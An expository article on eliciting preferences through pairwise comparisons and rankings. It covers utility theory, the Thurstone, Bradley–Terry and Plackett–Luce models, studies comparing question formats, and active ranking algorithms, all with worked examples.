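# Eliciting preferences by pairwise comparison and ranking, and how this differs from learning preference parameters

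## What rankings record and what utility numbers add

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, called queries, to learn what they prefer. The most common query is the pairwise comparison, which asks which of two options a person prefers, such as a flat by the station or one across the river. Other queries ask a person to pick the best option in a set or to rank the whole set. Psychologists, economists and market researchers have long used such queries, and companies that train language models now ask people which of two answers is better.

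The same pairwise comparisons can serve different purposes, which makes the purposes easy to confuse. A hiring committee wants one name. A search engine user wants the ten best pages, roughly in order. A hospital that has to weigh urgency against expected benefit in new cases may want numbers that set how much one criterion counts against the other. These purposes require different amounts of data and different assumptions about the person answering.

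### Orders, complete and incomplete

A preference relation records a person's judgments about pairs of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats these judgments as subjective, because they belong to some person or group, and comparative, because they evaluate one option relative to another. Strict preference and indifference are usually defined from weak preference, the judgment that A is at least as good as B. A person strictly prefers A to B if they judge A at least as good as B but not B at least as good as A, and is indifferent if they judge each at least as good as the other.

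Pairwise judgments form a ranking if they are complete and transitive. Completeness requires a judgment on every pair. Transitivity requires that anyone who finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, also finds A at least as good as C. A relation with both properties and no ties is a total order. A partial order is just as consistent but leaves some pairs undecided. Suppose someone prefers A to B and C to D and has given no other answers. Of the 24 ways to order the four options, six agree with both answers. These six are called the linear extensions of the partial order. Stober and Weiß (2022), in *Lower Bounds for Sorting 16, 17, and 18 Elements*, use the number of linear extensions to track how far a ranking is from complete.

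Gaps in a preference order are often harmless. Someone who has to pick one of five objects and knows that A is their favourite doesn't need to rank the other four. A little thought would close some gaps, but others may never close. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

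Transitivity is more contentious. The same entry describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each of these comparisons, the other two colours tie. Someone who decides each pair by the ball that differs will prefer box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. The standard reply is the money pump, in which a collector with such a cycle pays ten cents for each swap to a preferred item and, after three swaps, has the original item and thirty cents less. This argument assumes that each swap stays worth some payment, however many came before. It is also about what is rational, so it does not show that real answers will be free of cycles. No ranking fits a cycle, so a method that has to output a ranking must contradict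 at least one answer.

### Utility, and a coin toss

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) presents the theorem that, on a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. The theorem guarantees only that the numbers reproduce the order of preference. For three options ranked from best to worst, the utilities could be 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1 or any other decreasing sequence. Such utilities are called ordinal because they contain no information beyond the ranking.

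Two people who rank the same options identically can still choose differently between gambles. Suppose Ana values three holidays at 3, 2 and 1, and Ben values the same three at 100, 2 and 1. Both judge a gamble by its expected utility, the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Each can have the middle holiday for certain, or toss a fair coin for the best or the worst. For Ana, the toss is worth (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the same as the middle holiday, so Ana is indifferent. For Ben, it is worth (100 + 1)/2 = 50.5, compared with 2 for the middle holiday, so Ben takes the gamble. If both answer without error, pairwise comparisons between the three holidays cannot distinguish Ana from Ben, because they give the same answer to every comparison.

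We can also infer a person's utilities from their preferences between gambles. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed finding the gamble on the best and worst options that a person considers exactly as good as the middle one. For Ana that is the even toss. For Ben it is a gamble with only a 1 in 99 chance of the best holiday, since 100 × 1/99 + 1 × 98/99 = 2. On a scale from 0 for the worst holiday to 1 for the best, the middle one is at 0.5 for Ana and about 0.01 for Ben. Utilities are called cardinal, or interval-valued, when the distances between them are meaningful in this way. Their zero point and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so u and a·u + b describe the same preferences for any positive a.

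The method assumes that people judge gambles by expected utility. If someone dislikes risk itself, their answer will reflect that dislike as well as the value they place on the holiday. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses alternatives to expected utility.) The numbers also can't be compared between people, because the unit on each person's scale is arbitrary. Ben's 100 is not evidence that he would enjoy the best holiday more than Ana would.

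A table with one utility per option is no help with an option outside the table. To reach further, analysts assume a family of utility functions and use the answers to pick out one member. The unknown numbers that fix the member are the parameters. In the most common family utility is linear,

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ,

where x₁ to xₘ are an option's scores on m criteria, say a flat's size, quiet and closeness to work, and the parameters w₁ to wₘ are the weights. Three weights then give a utility to every flat in the city, including flats that do not exist yet. All of this depends on the family being right. A tenant who cares about a balcony only if it faces south has no weights of this kind, at least until someone adds "south-facing balcony" as a criterion of its own.

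### Five goals

Preference elicitation can have at least five goals: finding the best option, finding the top k options, ranking all the options, predicting answers to new queries, and recovering the preference parameters.

A complete ranking identifies the top k options for every k, including the single best option. Knowing the best option is not enough to determine the rest of the top k, and knowing the top k is not enough to determine the complete ranking. If the top k are unordered, they do not even identify the best option. A complete ranking also predicts every pairwise comparison among the ranked options, if the person answers without error and their preferences stay the same. It does not predict comparisons with options that are not on the list, or Ben's choice between the middle holiday and the coin toss.

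If a method predicts every pairwise answer correctly, the ranking follows from its predictions. A method that gets 95 percent of them right may still make its mistakes among the top few options, where they matter most. Its predictions may also form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can match.

Parameters provide the most information. If the assumed family of utility functions is right and the analyst knows every option's scores, the analyst can use the weights to calculate utilities, and from those a ranking, a shortlist and a winner. With a model of the person's errors, the analyst can also predict the probability of each answer. The analyst can't always work backwards from these results to the utilities or weights. Ana and Ben have the same ranking but different utilities, and an analyst can predict a person's answers well without knowing their weights.

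Researchers who teach computers to rank choose measures of success that suit the purpose. In *Preference Learning*, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish methods that learn a utility function from methods that learn the preference relation directly. To measure success, they use the correlation between predicted and true ranks when the whole list matters, measures based only on the top places for web search, and the position of the target when only one item is wanted.

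*Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2003) reports an experiment that shows how far predicting the best action diverges from predicting the full ranking. The experiment simulated agents that rank actions by expected utility, and trained a program to predict the ranking from the probabilities that an agent faced. The program learned a separate rule for each pair of actions and let the rules vote. For c actions, one version learned from all c(c − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, and another from only the c − 1 preferences that involve the best action. With 20 actions, that is 190 and 19 preferences per training example. Using the smaller set raised the error rate on the best action only slightly, from 24.0 to 26.4 percent, but lowered the correlation between predicted and true rankings from 0.97 to 0.70. When the program instead learned from every preference except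 those involving the best action, the correlation stayed at 0.97 while the error rate rose to 32.3 percent. The simulated agents had error-free preferences, unlike people, so the percentages will not carry over to people. But it will probably still be true that comparisons with the best action contain very little information about how the other actions rank against one another.

### How many comparisons an order takes

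Fifteen options form 15 × 14/2 = 105 pairs. If the answers are reliable, there is no need to ask about every pair, because many answers follow by transitivity. For example, if someone prefers A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Finding only the best option takes 14 comparisons, because 14 options must be eliminated and each comparison can eliminate one.

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed for a complete ranking. Fifteen options can be ordered in 15! ways, about 1.3 trillion. Each answer splits the orders that are still possible into two groups, and in the worst case the larger group remains. A procedure with q comparisons can therefore guarantee a complete ranking only if 2^q is at least 15!. Since log₂(15!) is about 40.25, the lower bound is 41 comparisons. Peczarski (2011) notes in *Towards Optimal Sorting of 16 Elements* that 13, 14 and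 15 items all need more comparisons than their lower bounds, and that the minimum for 15 is 42, which the Ford–Johnson algorithm from 1959 achieves. For 16 items the lower bound is 45, and Stober and Weiß proved by exhaustive computer search that the minimum is 46.

One comparison more or less hardly matters in a survey, but the drop from 105 to 42 does. To achieve it, the procedure must choose each query based on earlier answers, which rules out a printed questionnaire, and the answers must be free of error. A sorting procedure does not return to a pair whose order it has already inferred, so one early mistake can leave an option permanently in the wrong place. The 63 extra comparisons would be redundant for a perfectly reliable respondent, but they provide a check on an ordinary respondent's answers.

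### When answers vary

Ordinary respondents do contradict themselves. The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), made this the basis of measurement. Someone who compares the same two handwriting samples on several occasions will not always favour the same one. Thurstone supposed that each sample produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the person reports whichever impression happens to be higher. This is a random utility model: the person compares utilities disturbed by random noise. In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, the noise follows a normal curve, has the same spread for every option and is independent from one option to the next. Then

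P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B))/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the unit of utility is the standard deviation of one option's noise.

The Bradley–Terry model puts a logistic curve in place of the normal one. Each option has a positive strength π, and

P(A over B) = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B)) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))),

with u as the logarithm of π. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect some two dozen derivations of this formula, and report that in practice its fit and that of Thurstone's model are usually very similar.

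Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, applies the formula to 372 comparisons from a taste test of four variants of one product. The fitted strengths, which make each variant's expected number of wins equal its actual number, are 0.108, 0.519, 0.229 and 0.143 for variants 1 to 4. Tasters preferred variant 2 to variant 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 percent; the model gives 0.519/(0.519 + 0.108) = 0.83. Nobody compared variant 3 with variant 4, but the model uses their results against the other variants to predict a probability of 0.229/(0.229 + 0.143) = 0.62 that a taster would prefer variant 3. A simple count of wins would have been misleading, because variant 1 has the lowest strength of the four but more wins (66) than variant 3 (56) or variant 4 (45), having taken part in more than twice as many comparisons as either. Bradley also checked the model against a less restrictive one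 with a separate probability for every pair, and found no reason to doubt the simpler formula.

For larger sets, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed that the chance of choosing A from a set is π(A) divided by the sum of the strengths in the set. This follows from Luce's choice axiom, which implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. The Plackett–Luce model applies the rule repeatedly to produce a ranking. The person picks a favourite, sets it aside, picks a favourite from the rest, and so on:

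P(A, then B, then C) = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B) + π(C)) × π(B)/(π(B) + π(C)).

If the taste-test strengths also applied to rankings, the order 2, 3, 4, 1 would have probability 0.519 × 0.229/0.481 × 0.143/0.251, or about 0.14. It is the most probable of the 24 possible orders, but tasters would produce a different one about six times out of seven.

Ernst Zermelo published what is now called the Bradley–Terry formula in the late 1920s, for chess tournaments, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Luce's axiom followed in 1959 and Robin Plackett's work on rankings in 1975. The economist Daniel McFadden, by his own account in Access Magazine, drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to build models that predict choices from the attributes of the options. Hamilton and colleagues list later uses of Bradley–Terry, including wine tasting, journal citations and the development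 of large language models.

Each comparison records only an order, but repeated comparisons can yield distances when a person's choices are inconsistent. A 95 to 5 split between two options implies that they lie much further apart than a 55 to 45 split would. If the person always chose consistently, the comparisons would show the order of the options but not the distances between them. When one group of options always beats the rest, the estimated gap between the groups grows without limit. Hamilton and colleagues therefore assume that, however the options are divided into two groups, at least one option in each group beats an option in the other at least once.

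Estimating choice frequencies takes many answers. Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* that the ideal case for the law of comparative judgment is a single observer who makes several hundred judgments on every pair. Fifteen options form 105 pairs, so even 200 judgments per pair come to 21,000, while a respondent who made no errors could rank the same options with 42. Pooling many people's answers reduces the number each person must give, but the "noise" then includes real differences in taste between them.

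Utility differences inferred from noise in people's choices need not match the differences that determine how they choose between gambles. Almost anyone would choose two dollars over one dollar every time, and a million dollars over one dollar every time. Because the frequencies are the same, they cannot show that the second difference in utility is larger, but choices between suitable gambles would. Using Bradley–Terry utilities in an expected-utility calculation assumes that the two scales agree, and that assumption needs separate evidence.

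### Differences and scale

Multiplying every Bradley–Terry strength by ten leaves all the probabilities unchanged, because it adds the same constant to every utility u, and the constant cancels out of the differences. Comparisons can therefore fix only utility differences, however many answers are collected, and analysts settle the rest by convention. Bradley makes the strengths sum to 1, while econometricians usually set the utility of one base option to zero. So the claim that an option has positive utility, or twice the utility of another, has no meaning in a fitted model.

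The unit is a convention too. *Multiple Choice*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, points out that multiplying every utility, noise included, by the same positive number does not change a person's choices. The lecture text *Static Discrete Choice Models* makes the same point for any distribution of the noise. So analysts fix the size of the noise and measure utility against it. The Bradley–Terry formula already fixes the noise, so a utility difference of 1 always means a 73 percent chance of choosing the option with higher utility.

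The same ambiguity affects feature weights. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Bradley Terry model* describes a version, due to A. Springall, in which the logarithm of an option's strength is a weighted sum of its features. Suppose a tenant's weights are 2 for space and 1 for quiet. Doubling both the weights and the noise leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, so we cannot use comparisons to distinguish a tenant who cares twice as much from one who answers half as erratically. In both cases, one unit of space is worth two units of quiet, and this ratio is enough to describe trade-offs within one person's preferences. But we cannot conclude that a tenant with fitted weights of 4 and 2 cares more about space than a neighbour with weights of 2 and 1, since the neighbour may simply have answered less carefully.

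## Pairs, top choices and full rankings as ways of asking

A full ranking reveals more about a person's preferences than a top choice does, and a top choice reveals more than a pairwise comparison, but the more revealing answers also take more work and leave more room for mistakes. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares four question formats on problems where options have several attributes and no option is best on all of them. A computer first discards any option if another is better on one attribute and at least as good on the rest. The person's answers then guide the choice among the remaining options.

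### Four formats

Suppose someone's true order of five job offers is A, B, C, D, E, and the offers arrive in the order C, E, A, D, B. In the pairwise format, the winner of each comparison is compared with the next offer. C beats E, A beats C, and A then beats D and B. This shows that A is the best and that C is better than E, but 12 of the 120 possible orders are still consistent with these results. How much the comparisons reveal depends on the order of arrival. Four comparisons would give a complete ranking if every new offer won, but would identify only the favourite if the first offer won every time.

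In the ranking format, the person keeps a sorted list and inserts each new offer in its place, which gives a total order. In the clustering format, the person picks the best offer and sorts the others into groups, say B and C in a better group and D and E in a worse one. In the top-rank format, the person orders the best few offers (three, in this study) and leaves the rest in one unsorted group. Both clustering and top-rank give partial orders. A ranking can also be built from the top down with next-best queries, which means repeatedly asking the person for their favourite among the options not yet ranked, as some voting methods do.

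The study's model accepts only pairs, so Zintgraf and colleagues converted every answer into pairs. From a ranking, they paired each option with the one directly below it: A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E. From a clustering, they paired the best option with each member of the better group, and each member of the better group with each member of the worse one. With A on top and two groups of two, that makes 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 pairs, compared with four from the top-rank format.

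The program fits a Gaussian process to these pairs. This model estimates the utility of every possible option, and how uncertain each estimate is, by assuming that options with similar attributes have similar utilities. Each comparison raises the estimates for the preferred option and similar ones, lowers them for the rejected option and those similar to it, and reduces the uncertainty around both. The program then shows the person the option with the largest expected improvement over the best one so far. This option may have a high estimate or a very uncertain one.

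### What one answer can reveal

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If all 120 orders of five options are equally likely at the start, an answer that leaves r of them possible carries log₂(120/r) bits.

| Answer about five options | Orders still possible | Pairs implied | Bits, at most |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One pairwise comparison | 60 | 1 | 1 |
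| Top choice | 24 | 4 | 2.3 |
| Best option, then two groups of two | 4 | 8 | 4.9 |
| Top three in order | 2 | 9 | 5.9 |
| Full ranking | 1 | 10 | 6.9 |

Choosing A as the best of five items implies four pairwise results but gives only 2.3 bits of information, because each result makes the next less surprising. Before any answer, A has an even chance of beating B. Once A has beaten B, the chance that it also beats C is 2/3, and the chances that it then beats D and E are 3/4 and 4/5. The four results therefore give 1, 0.58, 0.42 and 0.32 bits.

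These figures are upper limits. If an adviser is already 80 percent sure that A is the favourite and gives each of the others 5 percent, asking for the top choice yields 1.1 bits on average. Errors reduce the information even more. A comparison that a person gets wrong one time in five yields at most 0.28 bits.

Assumptions about preferences also reduce what there is to learn. If five curries differ only in heat, and a person always prefers the one closer to their ideal heat, at most 11 of the 120 orders can occur, so a full ranking carries no more than 3.5 bits. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011) generalises this to options with positions in d dimensions. The number of possible rankings of n options then grows like n²ᵈ, far more slowly than n!, so the lower bound on the number of comparisons needed is of the order of 2d log₂ n instead of n log₂ n.

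A full ranking of five options provides 6.9 bits from one question, but the person still has to work it out. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) measures mental effort by the number of pairwise comparisons, and describes a trade-off in which harder queries reduce the number of questions but increase the burden of each. Sorting five options takes up to seven comparisons, and finding the favourite takes four. By this measure, a ranking takes no less effort than seven well-chosen pairwise queries. If it is easier in practice, that must be for reasons the measure leaves out, such as reading each option only once and seeing them all side by side.

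### Treating a ranking as a set of pairs

Rank-breaking is statisticians' term for converting rankings into pairs. According to *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019), a ranking of the top m of k options implies m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs.

The ten pairs from a ranking of five options are not independent observations. If the person ranking them happens to favor option A that day, A may win all four of its pairs for that same reason. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) avoids this, under the Plackett–Luce model, by using each option in at most one pair, which leaves only two pairs from each ranking of five.

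Analysts can often split complete rankings into pairs and treat the pairs as independent. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) shows that an estimator that does this performs about as well as one that uses each ranking whole. Splitting partial orders is riskier. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) points out that if analysts give equal weight to every pair implied by a partial order, the estimates can stay wrong even with unlimited data.

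Keeping only neighbouring pairs from rankings, as Zintgraf and colleagues do, also has a drawback, because it can distort estimates of how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose a person's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, and A, B and C have strengths 6, 3 and 1. A then ranks above C in 86 percent of all rankings. But A and C are neighbours only when B is not between them, and B is between them in the most common ranking (A, B, C, with probability 0.45). Among the rankings where A and C are neighbours, A ranks above C only 79 percent of the time. An analyst who used only neighbouring pairs would still get the order of the three right, but would underestimate how far A is ahead of C. This error matters much more for measuring utility differences than for finding the best option. The same selection occurs under the normal noise that Zintgraf and colleagues assume.

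In *How Many Alternatives Can Be Ranked?*, Ock, Yi and colleagues asked 300 people to each make 15 pairwise comparisons between states of health and to rank sets of three, four and five. The pairs implied by the rankings matched the direct answers 82.8 percent of the time, and some of the mismatch is probably ordinary inconsistency. Predictions from the two formats correlated more closely for rankings of five (0.89) than for rankings of three (0.79), so there was no sign that longer lists did worse, at least up to five options.

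### Simulated users and real ones

Zintgraf and colleagues began with simulated users, whose true utilities they knew. Each user's utility was a weighted sum of five randomly drawn increasing curves, one for each attribute, so more of any attribute was always better. Utility ranged from 0 to 1, and the program added normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.1 before each answer. Averaged over 100 runs, ranking, clustering and top-rank all found better options than pairwise comparison after the same number of queries. They also levelled off at a higher utility, and their advantage was larger at the higher noise level. Full ranking generally did best, but at the higher noise level its lead over clustering and top-rank was not significant.

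The paper's explanation is that rankings give the model a better estimate of the whole utility function, which helps it select what to show next. Pairwise comparison also found options close to the best, but the model learned little about how the losing options compared with one another.

Two features of the simulation favoured the list formats. It treated every query as equal, so re-sorting ten options counted the same as comparing two. The simulated user also sorted the whole list again in every round, with fresh noise. In the pairwise format a losing option never came back, so a good option that lost by accident could recover only in a list.

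In the same simulations, the researchers tried starting the model from a linear utility function with equal weights. This helped at first, whatever the format, but a model that kept this assumption throughout eventually did worse than one that started without it, so the researchers dropped it after five queries. They also tried adding imaginary comparisons with an option that was best on everything and one that was worst on everything. This did not have the same drawback, because these comparisons assume only that more is better.

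Ranking lost its advantage when people answered the queries. Fifty participants recruited online chose among job offers that differed in salary, probation period and days of working from home. They answered on behalf of a fictional person whose tastes the researchers had described, so the true utility of each offer was known. In the one minute allowed for each format, they answered on average about 15 pairwise queries, but only 8 to 10 with ranking or clustering. All three formats reached similar utility. Participants most often felt that the program understood their preferences when they answered pairwise queries, and slightly more of them found ranking too much effort. Yet they most often put ranking first as a decision tool, and clustering came last.

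The researchers then used the pairwise and ranking formats in Amsterdam, where the municipality tests traffic-control settings with simulation software. They simulated 256 settings for one of the city's busiest areas during two hours of rush hour and scored each on 11 measures of delay and queue length. After they discarded the dominated settings, 75 remained. Two traffic experts searched these for the best one and stopped when they were satisfied.

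| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First format used | Pairwise | Ranking |
| Pairwise queries | 22 | 20 |
| Pairwise time (min:s) | 4:06 | 2:37 |
| Ranking queries | 8 | 12 |
| Ranking time (min:s) | 1:43 | 6:14 |

Both experts needed at most about half as many queries with ranking as with pairwise comparison, and both preferred ranking because it made options easier to compare. But each spent less time on the format they used second, so practice may explain the difference in time. The two experts arrived at the same setting with ranking and at different settings with pairwise comparison. This is encouraging for ranking, but with only two people and no measure of their true utilities, it doesn't show that the shared setting was better.

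Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that people might prefer ranking, despite the extra effort, because it gives them more control and lets them see earlier options again. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) offers some support from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. Participants tried six ballot formats, and their recommendations depended on how well a format let them express their preferences, while ease of use added little.

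A fairer test of efficiency gives each format the same amount of time. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared the behaviours of simulated robots, either two at a time or in groups. In seven of the ten sessions, the group format produced the better-trained robot in the same amount of time. The experts rated the group format more efficient and more useful, but found pairs easier. The group format had its own interactive display, which may have contributed to the result.

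Pairwise comparison is still the usual choice in this field. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) lists 21 methods that search for a person's preferred option among many trade-offs. Twelve use pairwise comparisons and three use rankings, including one that accepts either.

### Longer lists

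Asking people to rank items takes much less time than asking them about every pair. Sauro, Atkins and colleagues, in *How Hard Is It to Rank Items in Surveys?*, timed 541 people who ranked between 4 and 30 items by dragging them into order. The first ranking in a survey took about 7 seconds plus 5 seconds per item, or 47 seconds for eight items. In *Framing effects in factors influencing health professional staff decisions*, British health workers took five to eight minutes to answer all 28 pairwise questions about eight issues. The subjects were different and the health workers' questions probably needed more thought, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

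People may take less care when they rank long lists. By the formula of Sauro and colleagues, ranking ten items takes 57 seconds and ranking thirty takes 157. In the worst case, a careful sort needs 22 comparisons for ten items and at least 108 for thirty. At those counts, time per comparison would have to fall from 2.6 seconds to 1.5, so people are either comparing faster or skipping comparisons. The items themselves can also make ranking hard. Participants found ranking 10 to 15 tasks on a company's website about as hard as ranking two or three times as many animals.

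Asking people to rank the same list twice shows how much of the order is stable. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, had about 100 people rank ten life values, such as security and tradition, twice within minutes. Another 100 did best–worst scaling twice, picking the most and least important value in each of 11 sets of five or six. When the wording stayed the same, the average correlation between the two occasions (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones) was 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best–worst scaling. With ten values, a τ of 0.55 means about 10 of the 45 pairs switched order.

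The middle of the list was the least stable. Among all the people who ranked, including a third who saw reworded values the second time, 81 percent changed the value in sixth place, compared with 54 percent for first place and 62 percent for last. Best–worst scaling took 8.6 minutes, compared with 4.6 for ranking. It also showed each value six times, so some of its reliability must come from asking repeatedly.

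Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Studying different variations of ranking method*, found something similar over a week. Students ranked 14 health problems by which they would want cured first. The median correlation between a student's two rankings was 0.70 with one wording of the list and 0.81 with a more precise wording. Correlations for individual students ranged from −0.42, a partly reversed order, to 1.00, a nearly unchanged one. The groups' average rankings were steadier, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.97. The researchers could match both sets of answers for only 31 students, and everyone saw the items in the same starting order, which may have made the rankings look more stable than they were.

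A long ranking can therefore describe a group well enough and still record one person's preferences poorly. A ranking of ten items holds up to 21.8 bits of information, of which only 3.3 identify the favourite. Much of the rest concerns the middle of the list, where people are most likely to change their answers. An adviser who needs the middle order should ask about it more than once.

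## Ranking items from noisy votes without a model of the voters

When answers vary, someone has to decide how many comparisons to collect, and on which pairs. A model such as Bradley–Terry assumes a formula that ties all the answers together. In *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016) found that if the goal is only an order, assuming such a formula reduces the number of comparisons needed very little, unless some of the answers are almost certain in advance.

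### A score for every option

Suppose visitors to a survey website each see two options and pick one. Let M(i, j) be the chance that option i wins against option j, so that M(i, j) + M(j, i) = 1. Heckel and colleagues define the score of option i as

τ(i) = the average of M(i, j) over the n − 1 other options,

which is its chance of beating an opponent drawn at random. This is also known as the Borda score, after a voting rule.

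If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the scores rank the options in the same order as the utilities. If A has a higher utility than B, then A is more likely than B to beat any third option, and A beats B more than half the time. Every term in A's average is therefore larger than the matching term in B's. The same is true of any model in which the win probability rises with the utility difference, including Thurstone's.

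Scores are also defined when no such model fits, even if majority preferences form a cycle. But ranking by score can contradict a direct comparison. Suppose A beats each of B and C 55 percent of the time, and B beats C 95 percent of the time. A's score is 0.55 and B's is (0.45 + 0.95)/2 = 0.70, so B ranks first although A usually beats it. If C is removed, A ranks above B. This can't happen under Bradley–Terry, because A would have to beat C even more often than B does.

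### How active ranking works

The algorithm, called active ranking, takes as input a list of group sizes and a permitted error probability δ. To find the top ten of n items, the list has two groups, of sizes 10 and n − 10. For a full ranking, it has n groups of size one.

In each round, the algorithm compares each option it has not yet placed in a group with an opponent drawn at random from all the others, including those already placed. It then updates that option's win rate and confidence interval, but not the opponent's. Once an option is clearly on one side of every border between groups, the algorithm places it. It stops when it has placed every option.

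Suppose the goal is to find the top two of four options. An option joins the top group when its win rate is more than 4α above the third-highest, and the bottom group when its win rate is more than 4α below the second-highest, where α is the half-width of the confidence interval. In the paper's illustration, no option has been placed after 5 rounds. The best and worst options are placed by round 10, and the middle two by round 15.

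After t rounds, α, which sets the width of the confidence intervals, is roughly proportional to √(log(n log(t)/δ)/t). With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals contain every option's true score in every round. Ordinary confidence intervals would be too narrow, because the algorithm checks the results after each round and one unlucky streak could permanently put an option in the wrong group.

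Because of this guarantee, the algorithm needs many comparisons before it can place an option. The journal version (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses somewhat narrower intervals than the original, but with ten options and δ = 0.1, it can't place an option before round 64, or 640 comparisons, even if that option has won every time. In round 1,000 it still requires a lead of 26 percentage points. The 2016 version includes a test with five options in which the intervals at round 100 were about a sixth as wide as the theory prescribes, and the error rate stayed within the limit.

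*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) reports a practical trial in which active ranking, with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons, estimated the scores almost exactly as accurately as a plain count of wins. This is to be expected with such small budgets, because active ranking just counts wins against random opponents until it places its first option. A plain count also allows all the comparisons to run at the same time.

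### Why close options are expensive

The cost of a small gap is easiest to see with two options. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, and we name whichever option wins more of Q comparisons. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance of an error at no more than

exp(−2Q × 0.1²),

where 0.1 is A's margin over one half. This falls to 5 percent when Q = ln(20)/0.02, or about 150. (The journal version's last step takes the margin to be twice the gap between the two scores, when it is half that gap, and would give a figure of about 10.) The inequality is cautious, and a normal approximation suggests that about 65 comparisons would do. In either calculation, though, the number grows with one over the squared margin. If A wins only 55 percent of the time, Hoeffding's inequality asks for about 600 comparisons, and at 51 percent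 it asks for about 15,000.

With more options, what matters is the gap between an option's score and the nearest score on the other side of a border. For the top k, options inside the group need a clear lead over number k + 1, and options outside need to be clearly behind number k. Apart from constants and logarithms, active ranking needs

the sum, over all options, of 1/gap²

comparisons. Options far from the border have large gaps and drop out early. A questionnaire fixed in advance cannot exploit this. Shah and Wainwright showed that when the pairs are random and fixed in advance, counting wins is the best method up to a constant factor, with or without a model. To find the top k, it needs about n log n divided by the squared gap at the border.

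Suppose 100 options have evenly spaced scores, d apart. Ignoring constants and logarithms as before, the active method needs about 2.6/d² comparisons to find the best option, and the fixed method needs about 100/d². The active method loses most of this advantage when the goal is a full ranking, because it must then distinguish every option from a neighbour only d away, which also takes about 100/d² comparisons.

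Heckel and colleagues used data from two online surveys to estimate how many fewer comparisons an active design needs than a fixed one. People chose between pairs of environmental proposals for New York City in one survey, and pairs of educational proposals for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in the other. Their formulas imply that finding the ten best New York proposals would take about 30 times as many comparisons with a fixed design as with an active one. They also expect a large reduction for the OECD survey but give no figure.

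The factor of 30 was calculated from estimated scores, not measured by running the algorithm on the people who took the survey. It is also uncertain because some proposals in the analysis had as few as 50 ratings. A score based on that many ratings has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which could easily exceed the gap between the tenth and eleventh proposals.

### What a model can save

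The central theorem concerns algorithms that know which model the voters follow. Suppose every win probability lies between a fixed floor and one minus that floor, say between 1/4 and 3/4. Any algorithm that reliably ranks options under Bradley–Terry must then make, on average, at least

c × log(1/(2δ)) × the sum of 1/gap²

comparisons, where c depends on the floor. Active ranking achieves the same sum without knowing the model, apart from a constant and logarithmic factors. So knowing the model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The same is true of Thurstone's model and of other models with a known, smoothly rising curve.

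The proof relies on two sets of voters that an algorithm could mistake for each other. Before leaving out an option that belongs just outside the top ten, an algorithm has to rule out the possibility that this option is as strong as the tenth, and the tenth very slightly weaker than it seems. This alternative is also a Bradley–Terry model, so knowing that Bradley–Terry holds does not exclude it. The win probabilities under the two possibilities differ noticeably only in comparisons that involve that option, and the difference is proportional to the gap. Each such comparison provides information proportional to gap², so the algorithm needs about 1/gap² of them.

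A second part of the theorem shows that for any scores that some set of voters could produce above the floor, there is a Bradley–Terry model with exactly the same scores. In this sense, Bradley–Terry voters do not produce easier problems on average.

"At most a logarithmic factor" describes how the number of comparisons grows, so the difference in practice can still be large. The constant in the proof is 2,003 for active ranking and 1/16 for the general lower bound, although Heckel and colleagues did not try to narrow the gap. *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) shows that a model can help close this gap. Its algorithm assumes Bradley–Terry or a similar model, and as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, the average number of comparisons matches the theoretical minimum, including the constants.

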